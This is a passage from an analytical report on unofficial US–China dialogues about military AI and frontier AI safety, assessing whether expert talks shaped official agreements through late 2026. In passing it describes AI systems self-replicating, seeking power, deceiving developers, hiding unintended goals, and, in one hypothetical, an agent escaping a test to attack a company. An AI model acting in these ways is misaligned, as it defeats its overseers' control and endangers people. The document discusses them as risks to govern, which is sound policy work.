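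The case for standing programmes is reasonably strong. A series of meetings that takes several years to become frank is hard to replace, and participants who already know one another can resume sooner than strangers could start. Yao, like the organisers, credits repeated meetings of almost the same people with building personal trust. But continuity does little when a government makes attendance dangerous or has no interest in what its experts report.

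A handful of cases can't show how much any one condition matters, because the cases differ in many ways at once. The table also includes only cases that people noticed, so it would miss a small dialogue that quietly lost its grant or one that still meets in secret.

The fairest available comparison is between the DTRA-funded dialogue and the National Academies' talks with Chinese scientists. Both concerned nuclear weapons, involved the same two countries and faced the same political climate, but the Academies' talks were still going in late 2020, after the DTRA-funded one had closed. They may have continued because of who paid for them, or because the Academies weren't using them to press China into official negotiations. Beijing may also have been less nervous about sending scientists than about sending officers from its missile force.

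## Unofficial US–China dialogues on military AI

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, held the first round of a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Pentagon stopped paying for the nuclear dialogue the same year. The two institutes continued the AI talks through the COVID-19 pandemic and two changes of U.S. president. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by Chinese participants.

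By April 2024 the participants had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed much the same thing. The evidence that the experts' agreement led to the presidents' statement is mostly circumstantial, but if it did, this would be one of the most important results of US–China track-two dialogue.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

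Participants from both sides described the dialogue's origins in a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that by 2018 people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, but the two countries hardly communicated about it. He feared each would misread what the other was building. He also thought constructive nuclear norms had begun between two rivals and then spread, and he hoped AI norms could do the same.

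Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, traced the dialogue to a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, after which Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. She said the Chinese side also wanted a channel of communication and fewer misunderstandings.

Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, leads the American team. CISS draws on more than 20 Chinese experts, who don't all attend every round but meet among themselves between rounds. CISS also does research commissioned by Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. Officials probably listen to its members as a result, but Americans also have reason to wonder how freely those members speak.

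Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings, so no single government agency can close the dialogue by withdrawing its money. The teams meet in neutral countries, and met online during the pandemic. But Xiao said that new sanctions made it harder to hold meetings.

The teams published nothing about their discussions for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood various topics, including how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers of military AI, they may expect China to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and feel they have to hurry too. A competent Chinese memo on how AI fails weakens that argument for hurrying. Meserole said the memos helped participants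 argue against people who wanted to rush, but he didn't name a decision that changed as a result.

The teams also worked through invented crises, many of them written by Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The first were simple but included AI and nuclear weapons. Others covered AI-generated disinformation and accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side, trying to understand how an AI mistake in a conventional war could cause escalation.

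The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, and she found that their choices showed what each side feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said the games helped him see that AI could give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainties that lead to escalation. Almost all the players wanted to keep AI under human control.

That agreement is weak evidence of what either military would do in a war, because Schneider designed the games around dangers both countries share, which makes agreement more likely. The games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions, and these may be more informative because nobody designed the games to produce them.

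The talks also brought out a difference over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who moderated the webinar, had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, attributed this partly to philosophy and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to earn a profit sooner than American ones. Xiao added that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on the question.

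The exchange would have challenged any American assumption that all of China was racing towards AGI. But Schneider made the more important point for military stability: a government may hand strategic decisions to a machine once its leaders believe the machine is good enough, whether or not they are right.

### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. Xiao said they were encouraged by a joint glossary of nuclear terms that the UN Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, had published in 2022 after ten years of discussion. The AI teams chose a less ambitious format in which each side wrote its own definitions. As Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explained in April 2024, they compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies without trying to agree on shared ones. They discussed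 the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", at the ninth round in Munich in February 2024.

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out in August 2024. Its Chinese companion is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Neither side has accepted the other's definitions. Dong, who worked on the project, said the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, overstated the result when he praised a "common glossary", as did China Daily when it described the glossary as shared.

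The American entries on human control show how two governments could both promise it and mean different things. One definition of "meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target and context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must be properly trained. Another entry quotes the Pentagon's rule that autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Depending on what "appropriate" means, a weapon that selects its own targets once activated could satisfy this rule with very little human involvement.

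Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides proposed 20 terms about risk at the 12th round in Munich in February 2025, and that each then defined nine of them. Some of the American definitions are very precise. A catastrophic risk, for example, is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. By January 2026 the American team had added only one more term. This is slow compared with the pace of the technology, although the participants probably learned more from the work than readers did.

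### Essays in place of joint proposals

The dialogue's other publications are mostly sets of signed essays in which participants reply to one another. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, a weapon or other system acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. Using AI in that response adds another chance of failure.

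Melanie Sisson suggests several ways to decide which dangers to address first, such as multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. But she concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the technologies closest to deployment.

Kahl, a former American official, replied that agreements would be hard to check because a drone with AI software looks much like one without it. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar at CISS, raised a similar problem, that the person nominally in charge of a system may do little more than give formal approval. In both cases, outsiders can't easily see whether a government is keeping a promise about AI.

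In January 2026 participants published a set of essays on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* built on remarks Kahl made at the latest round. Chan proposed common safety guidelines for AI models, so that a terrorist whom an American system refused to help couldn't turn to a less restrictive Chinese one. He also wanted the two countries to exchange information about attempted misuse and to set up emergency channels, partly in case an attacker tried to make one country's network look like the source of an attack on the other.

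Qi Haotian of Peking University broadly agreed, but warned against restrictions that would hold back legitimate development or widen the technological gap between countries. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, doubted that two countries could do enough alone, because AI spreads much more easily than nuclear technology. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thought Chan's proposals made sense but might not be enough while the major powers were using advanced technologies against each other. He ended with what he called a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a formula for coexistence that both could accept.

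CSCAP's steering committee could hardly have put that sentence in a memorandum. Participants can raise such subjects in signed essays because nobody else has to agree. But an official reading them can't tell which proposals the other side's experts would support as a group, let alone which ones its government would support. Non-state actors are also a subject that suits both governments, since neither would have to limit its own forces.

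### A joint text on testing weapons

A separate dialogue did produce a joint text. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series that took up AI around 2018. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020, when the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing. For instance, the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese used a word that translated as "platform".

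In one exercise, an imaginary country's autonomous weapon killed a pilot from another country. The weapon's owner tried to show that an algorithm was at fault. Participants realised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. A former senior American official said this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles. The same official recalled a Chinese counterpart suggesting, possibly as a joke, that a 75% safety level would be enough, and asking whether that would mean "one dead American".

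The group then turned to how armed forces should test AI. One proposal was a standard for investigating accidents, so that a rival could trust that a weapon's owner had found the cause before putting it back into service. The American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before the meeting in Thailand in May 2024 and intended to report back afterwards.

The dialogue that DefenseScoop reported probably produced the Center for a New American Security's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, although DefenseScoop doesn't name the host. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed the paper in December 2024 after nearly two years of work. The Center, a Washington think tank, published a summary, and INHR, another organisation involved in unofficial dialogues, published the full text.

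The paper has 22 recommended practices. It recommends that armed forces test AI in conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use it, keep testing after deployment, and identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems. It keeps the proposal on accidents in weaker form, advising that governments and international agencies "should consider establishing standards" for investigations.

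This text is more useful to an official than a set of essays because both Chinese and American experts accepted it. A researcher could also search later military regulations for each of the 22 practices, but a match wouldn't prove influence, since some of them, such as building testing into a system's design from the start, are standard engineering advice. The accident standard would be a better test because it is more distinctive. Neither government is known to have adopted that standard from this paper.

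### Did the experts prepare the nuclear statement?

Biden and Xi made their statement at a meeting in Lima, Peru. Shanahan told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He didn't say which dialogue he meant, and the one he had described to DefenseScoop seems to be separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua series. More than one dialogue may therefore deserve credit.

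The chronology gives the claim some support. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams used nuclear scenarios early on. In the commentary Brookings published in April 2024, they reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The presidents affirmed a very similar principle seven months later.

But the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Kahl held the Pentagon's top policy post when it published the review, so on the American side the idea may have passed from government into the dialogue.

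China may have agreed to say this publicly in November 2024 because Chinese experts told their foreign ministry that the Americans were serious and that China would give up nothing by accepting the principle. CISS's ties to the ministry make this plausible. But American officials could also make the case directly, through the channel between Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi and in the official AI talks that May. Or China may simply have wanted a modest success at its last summit with Biden.

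MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each government wanted humans in control for its own reasons and didn't make its policy depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce this position, which would leave little role for persuasion. Unofficial talks could still have helped with the announcement, since experts who had already found acceptable wording could have saved officials some work.

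The people closest to the Brookings dialogue claim less than Shanahan does. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl said only that the teams had agreed on the principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and credited the glossary with progress on human control of nuclear weapons. The glossary seems unlikely to have led to that progress, because the teams reported their agreement four months before they published it, and the American version has no entry on nuclear decisions.

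In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun and Qi praise the presidents' statement without crediting their own dialogue. Qi does write that track-two talks on AI have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. He then calls for the talks' findings to break through bureaucratic barriers, which suggests that getting them into Chinese policy is still difficult.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether the dialogue influenced the statement:

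| Evidence | Would suggest influence | Would suggest coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign ministry papers from 2024 | Officials cite the experts' agreement when recommending the statement | Officials cite only American requests or the needs of the summit |
| Notes of the dialogue's earlier rounds | Chinese experts accept the principle before their government has a position | Chinese experts repeat a position their government already holds |
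| Drafts of the statement | Distinctive wording comes from the dialogue | Wording comes from the 2022 American policy |
| Negotiators' recollections | Chinese officials say the experts changed their advice | Chinese officials say they had never objected |

Nobody has published any of this. For now, it seems reasonable to believe that unofficial talks made the statement somewhat easier to reach, particularly for China, but there is no good evidence that it would have been impossible without them.

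### What the presidents promised

The two presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They didn't sign a treaty, define human control or agree on how to verify it. In the essays on non-state actors, Zheng calls the agreement "largely symbolic" but thinks it showed that the two countries can still agree about unacceptable risks.

The promise concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could affect many steps before that decision. For example, one AI system might mistakenly detect incoming missiles in satellite data, and another might recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might then approve it. Because a human made the decision, both governments could say they had kept their word, although nearly everything the president knew came from machines. Qi similarly writes that AI's role in strategic affairs goes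 beyond "controlling the button", because armed forces are building it into many parts of their decision-making. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and wants the two countries to identify which uses are too dangerous.

Verification would be harder than it was for missiles, because a satellite can photograph a silo but can't show whether an officer is free to reject a computer's advice. Neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command systems. An earlier commentary in China-US Focus warned that such statements would be difficult to verify and enforce, even if both governments made them in parallel.

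The statement reveals little about either government's intentions, since one that secretly planned to automate part of its nuclear command system would probably promise the same thing. It is better evidence that the two governments can discuss the subject at all, and it gives later negotiators something to build on. Kahl, for instance, has suggested adding a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

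### Interest or trust

In June 2026 R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, appeared with Xiao at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded there with Hass, he said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. The two governments don't trust each other on AI, but both worry that it could lead them into a war neither wants, or help terrorists make biological weapons.

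Edelman's description of the work largely fits the drafting theory. He said officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so outsiders can explore ideas for them, and governments can then adopt the results or deny any connection with them. He claimed only that track two may contribute better ideas, not that it has better access than official talks. Hass said progress had been very uneven, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and occasional large steps forward.

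Other participants give trust a larger role. Meserole said private dinners and early in-person meetings created enough trust for the dialogue to continue online during the pandemic. Xiao said the experts had built mutual understanding and trust. These accounts are consistent with Edelman's, since people can trust colleagues they have known for years while their governments remain suspicious.

Xiao disagrees with him more clearly about what governments need. In her reply to Sisson, she wrote that rebuilding basic mutual trust was "the only viable path forward" for confidence-building measures on AI. If she is right, experts can use their relationships to prepare proposals, but governments will do little with those proposals while relations are bad. A loss of official interest would also matter. Track-two participants cited in the NPR report on KPBS found the Trump administration less engaged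 with the dialogues than its predecessors.

Each view seems to fit a different part of the agenda. Shared interest may be enough for the two countries to exchange warnings about terrorists, because neither has to expose its own forces. But limits on AI in nuclear command would require each government to rely on promises it couldn't check. Sun thinks the two sides should for now build on the principle they have already agreed on and not rush into substantive military talks.

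## Unofficial dialogues on frontier AI safety

Other unofficial dialogues deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Participants discuss dangers that could arise without a war between the United States and China, such as a terrorist using a commercial AI system to design a pathogen or a developer losing control of a system it had built. AI researchers and companies therefore play a larger part in these talks than retired generals do.

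In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an official AI dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Unofficial texts had already suggested both ideas, but no published evidence shows that officials took either idea from them, and both have simpler explanations.

### The scientists' joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI researchers from China and the West to write joint statements. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes the dialogues. The best-known participants are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work in Canada, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton of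 the second and third, so at least two participants have returned.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings between 2023 and 2025. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), by recent graduate Yaqi Li, adds a fifth, in London, but gives no date or result for it.

The scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They called for coordinated global action and asked governments to register the most capable models, track AI incidents and require independent audits. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

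Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

The Venice statement of September 2024 addressed how governments might enforce such limits. Noema's version, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed that developers show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. Experts and safety authorities from different countries would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for independent research on verification, so that one country could check another's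 safety claims.

The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 focused on AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and on systems that hide this. The participants again asked for safety assurances from developers and for red lines that countries could verify. The meeting took place just before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks at the conference (Concordia AI, *World AI Conference Recap*, 2025), so the timing may have given the scientists some access to Chinese officials.

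These statements are specific enough for an outsider to check against later events. By September 2026, the assurances the scientists had asked for were far from routine. Only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column reposted by Jewish World Review (Thorbecke, 2026).

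IDAIS comes closer to Peter Haas's idea of an epistemic community than CSCAP did, because its members largely agree on what could go wrong and why. However, researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated have little reason to attend. A joint statement is therefore useful evidence that some scientists in both countries are worried, but it doesn't show that the meeting changed anyone's mind.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, goes further and claims that such statements have informed official negotiations. The sentence does not name a negotiation or an official who used a statement. Li argues that the participants advise their own governments on AI, which would make such influence possible, but he gives no example of such advice.

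### The consensus text of October 2025

The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, and the China-US Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The participants were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. Their agreement, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), contains 20 recommendations on subjects from computer chips to wireless networks, including six in its chapter on AI.

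The participants wanted the two governments to start official talks on AI safety and security, focused on methods for testing models. They didn't think the countries could realistically agree on common standards soon, so they suggested making each country's tests compatible with the other's. If American and Chinese laboratories used comparable tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, each could understand the other's results even if they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

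They also recommended a high-level dialogue between leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control, which would continue during bilateral disputes. They proposed that the two countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and wanted contact points that would survive changes of government.

Such talks are difficult partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Americans who discuss "AI security" mostly mean dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while NPR reporting carried by KPBS suggests that Chinese officials think more about the stability of their regime and about making their own hardware. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to discuss AI *anquan* and arrive with quite different agendas.

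The consensus has a political weakness too. The participants recommended AI safety talks, but they also wanted both governments to replace broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for uses that don't affect national security. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association. The text doesn't make safety talks conditional on access to chips, but an American official who opposes chip sales might well distrust the rest of the text.

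The participants called track-two conversations "often the only functioning venue" for substantive exchange on these issues. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim was roughly true of AI. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that week that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side didn't acknowledge discussing the subject, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

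### Other channels and the count of a dozen

On 25 August 2026, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, in Beijing for the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, says the series began in 2023. The agenda covered AI, political trust and trade. The meeting is evidence that officials were willing to hear Americans on AI, but the summary does not report what the Americans said, who hosted the meeting or whether it produced any result.

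Outside IDAIS, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March 2026 to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI. Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, hosted a forum on AI safety at the World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025 and has written research with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Its newsletters are a main English-language source on what Chinese experts think, so foreigners who rely on them get part of their view of the debate from an organisation that wants more cooperation.

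| Channel | Hosts | Participants | Frequency | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum and local partners | Senior AI scientists | Four meetings from 2023 to 2025, possibly five by 2026 | Joint statements |
| Digital-economy dialogue | National Committee and China-US Green Fund | Former officials, scholars, industry | Eight rounds by October 2025 | Consensus text |
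| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Not reported | Chinese agencies and think tanks, Asia Society and other Americans | Three rounds since 2023 | Proposals, not detailed in the MLex summary |
| Fudan workshop | Fudan University | Safe AI Forum researchers and Chinese scholars | One meeting, March 2026 | Fudan's account of the meeting |

Thorbecke writes that Chinese and Western groups have held "a dozen" track-two or track 1.5 discussions since 2023. She doesn't say who counted them. She takes other figures from Concordia AI's annual report on AI safety in China, so this one may come from there too.

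It's also unclear what Thorbecke's count of a dozen includes. It presumably refers to series of meetings, because just four series add up to 15 individual meetings: six rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue between February 2024 and June 2026, four IDAIS meetings, three rounds of the Track 1.5 dialogue, and the National Committee's rounds of 2024 and 2025. The count also covers Western groups in general, so some of the dozen may have had no American participants.

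*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) also found that the number of track-two dialogues had grown. The growth is probably real, but like Brian Job's count of Asia-Pacific meetings, it is weak evidence of influence. Several dialogues may draw on the same few experts.

### The official talks

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the talks as positive in tone but producing no joint statement or specific project.

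In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Unofficial dialogues should be good at preventing such a mismatch, since participants can ask what the other side wants from official talks. If anyone did warn the American organisers, the warning was not enough to prevent the mismatch in this case.

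The governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years, although Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China announced that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that it was hard to "put on guardrails" while the two countries were competing.

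The talks took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held them in September during a round of trade consultations in the United States. Responsibility had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators, and experts who had spent years building contacts at the State Department might now have needed them at the Treasury. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American agency is clearly responsible for reducing AI risks with China, and that China has a similar problem.

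The new arrangement also puts AI safety close to disputes over chips and tariffs. Thorbecke had warned two weeks earlier that the talks needed protection from wider economic competition, because either side might otherwise use them as leverage. China's suspension of arms control talks in 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan suggests that her concern was justified.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later in September, and each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of an International Business Times article, quotes both. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version used almost the same sentences, with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November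 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026".

Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that, as of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and attacked another American company, officials would have to decide whether China needed to be told without yet knowing whether Chinese systems were at risk. They might also hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness they hadn't yet fixed.

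*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Kyle Chan suggested at a Brookings event in October that they start by sharing limited information, including about incidents the press has already reported (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026). This would let officials practise using the channel without revealing much.

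### What happened in November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost apparently taken from The Straits Times, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

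Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, also includes a narrower version from him, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Under that version, a commander could start an operation and leave autonomous weapons to choose the targets.

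This understanding is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement because it rests so far on an American official's account. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

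The presidents discussed AI in November, but it's unclear whether the promised exchange took place. English-language coverage up to 28 November doesn't seem to mention a separate session of the dialogue, or any result on testing models or running the incident channel. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough.

### What participants wanted and what they complained about

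Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, told NPR that participants in her dialogues had expressed a sense of "shared vulnerability" to AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in talks on military AI, had noticed that his Chinese counterparts now admitted China was behind in some areas but thought AI too important not to discuss. Neither could show that Chinese leaders felt the same way. Still, an admission of weakness is more informative than a general statement of goodwill, because a spokesman has less reason to volunteer it.

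Scott Kennedy, whose think tank CSIS runs an economic dialogue that includes AI, was less hopeful. He thought track-two talks could buy time and prepare for official engagement, but said "they're not going to solve the giant problems on their own". He thought they needed some support from both governments, and he saw a vacuum of leadership.

Yet the Trump administration, which other participants had found less engaged with track two than its predecessors, agreed to the incident channel about a week after NPR's report. This suggests that official progress on AI doesn't depend on close official interest in track two. The earlier dialogues may still have helped, since officials may have used ideas that experts had already given them.

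Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects proposals that Chinese experts published around the May summit. Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, called a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She recommended narrower measures, including exchanges on testing, parallel exercises on AI risks, a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted incident reporting and early warning, but she said China would not accept a risk framework that the United States had defined alone.

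The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay on the day Trump arrived. The essay proposed that China and the United States treat AI as a subject on which to build "constructive strategic stability". It warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argued that only these two countries had the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules. It cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how quickly capabilities were advancing.

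CICIR is less independent than a university, so its essay is weak evidence of what Chinese experts privately believe. It may be better evidence of what the security establishment would tolerate, because an institute so close to the state would probably not have published an argument for cooperation with Washington on that day if its ministry had strongly objected.

Some American arguments for dialogue could make Chinese participants more guarded. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing. She valued the talks because they showed Americans where China was going with AI, and asked why anyone would give up the chance to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also confirms what a Chinese host might already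 suspect.

### Which ideas appeared first in unofficial texts

Most of the official steps had some unofficial forerunner, but each also had another likely source.

| Official step | Earlier unofficial text | Similarity | Another likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | IDAIS statement, October 2023 | Loose, since it sought global action | Biden and Xi's own agreement of November 2023 |
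| New AI dialogue, May 2026 | National Committee text, October 2025 | Close | The governments' own talks in 2024 |
| Aim of keeping AI from non-state actors, May 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua essays, January 2026 | Close | Alarm over Mythos, released in April 2026 |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Venice statement, 2024, and Chan's essay, January 2026 | Loose in the Venice statement, close in Chan's essay | Existing military hotlines |
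| Exchange on testing models, expected November 2026 | National Committee text, October 2025 | Close | American officials' own work on testing |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Sun Chenghao's proposals, May 2026 | Loose, since he discussed nuclear systems | The presidents' nuclear statement of 2024 |

Chan proposed emergency channels in January, and Xiao proposed incident communication in May, four months before the governments announced the incident channel. Xiao works at an institute that does research for the Chinese foreign ministry, so officials there could easily have heard the idea from her. But the two governments already had a defence hotline, so they didn't need a professor to suggest another one. A distinctive detail from Chan's or Xiao's work in the channel's final rules would be much better evidence of influence.

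Similarity between the experts' proposals and official policy is weak evidence of influence here, because they proposed so many things. The governments have clearly begun to act on only one of the six AI recommendations in the National Committee's text, the call for official safety talks. They have not announced an agreement to leave each other's data centres alone, a loss-of-control dialogue among leading companies, or joint work on data sets. Considering only the call for talks would overstate how well the text predicted official policy.

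The date on a text can also mislead. The National Committee's agreement is dated October 2025 but was evidently revised later, because it mentions a TikTok deal that followed the meeting. This hardly matters for a summit the next May, but it would if an official had made a similar proposal in November, because it would be unclear which came first.

Bessent's speech is the closest thing to a visible link between an unofficial text and an official step. The National Committee's dialogue had asked for official talks on testing models, and Bessent told the Committee that he expected to hold such talks. This shows that the Committee can get a hearing from the official in charge, but not that he had read its recommendations.

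Ideas can also move from official talks to unofficial ones. Sarah Beran, the Committee's incoming president, told NPR before the September summit that her organisation would hold its next meeting within a couple of months. Its staff were considering how to use whatever the two presidents said about AI as a starting point for the discussion.

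## How far the model fits AI safety

An organiser who wants to help the two governments with AI will mostly work from a model that developed around nuclear weapons. States owned those weapons, took years to change them and could count one another's missile silos from space. Frontier AI differs on all three points. However, the Chinese institutes taking part are about as close to their government as those in earlier dialogues were.

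### What is harder than in the Cold War, and what isn't

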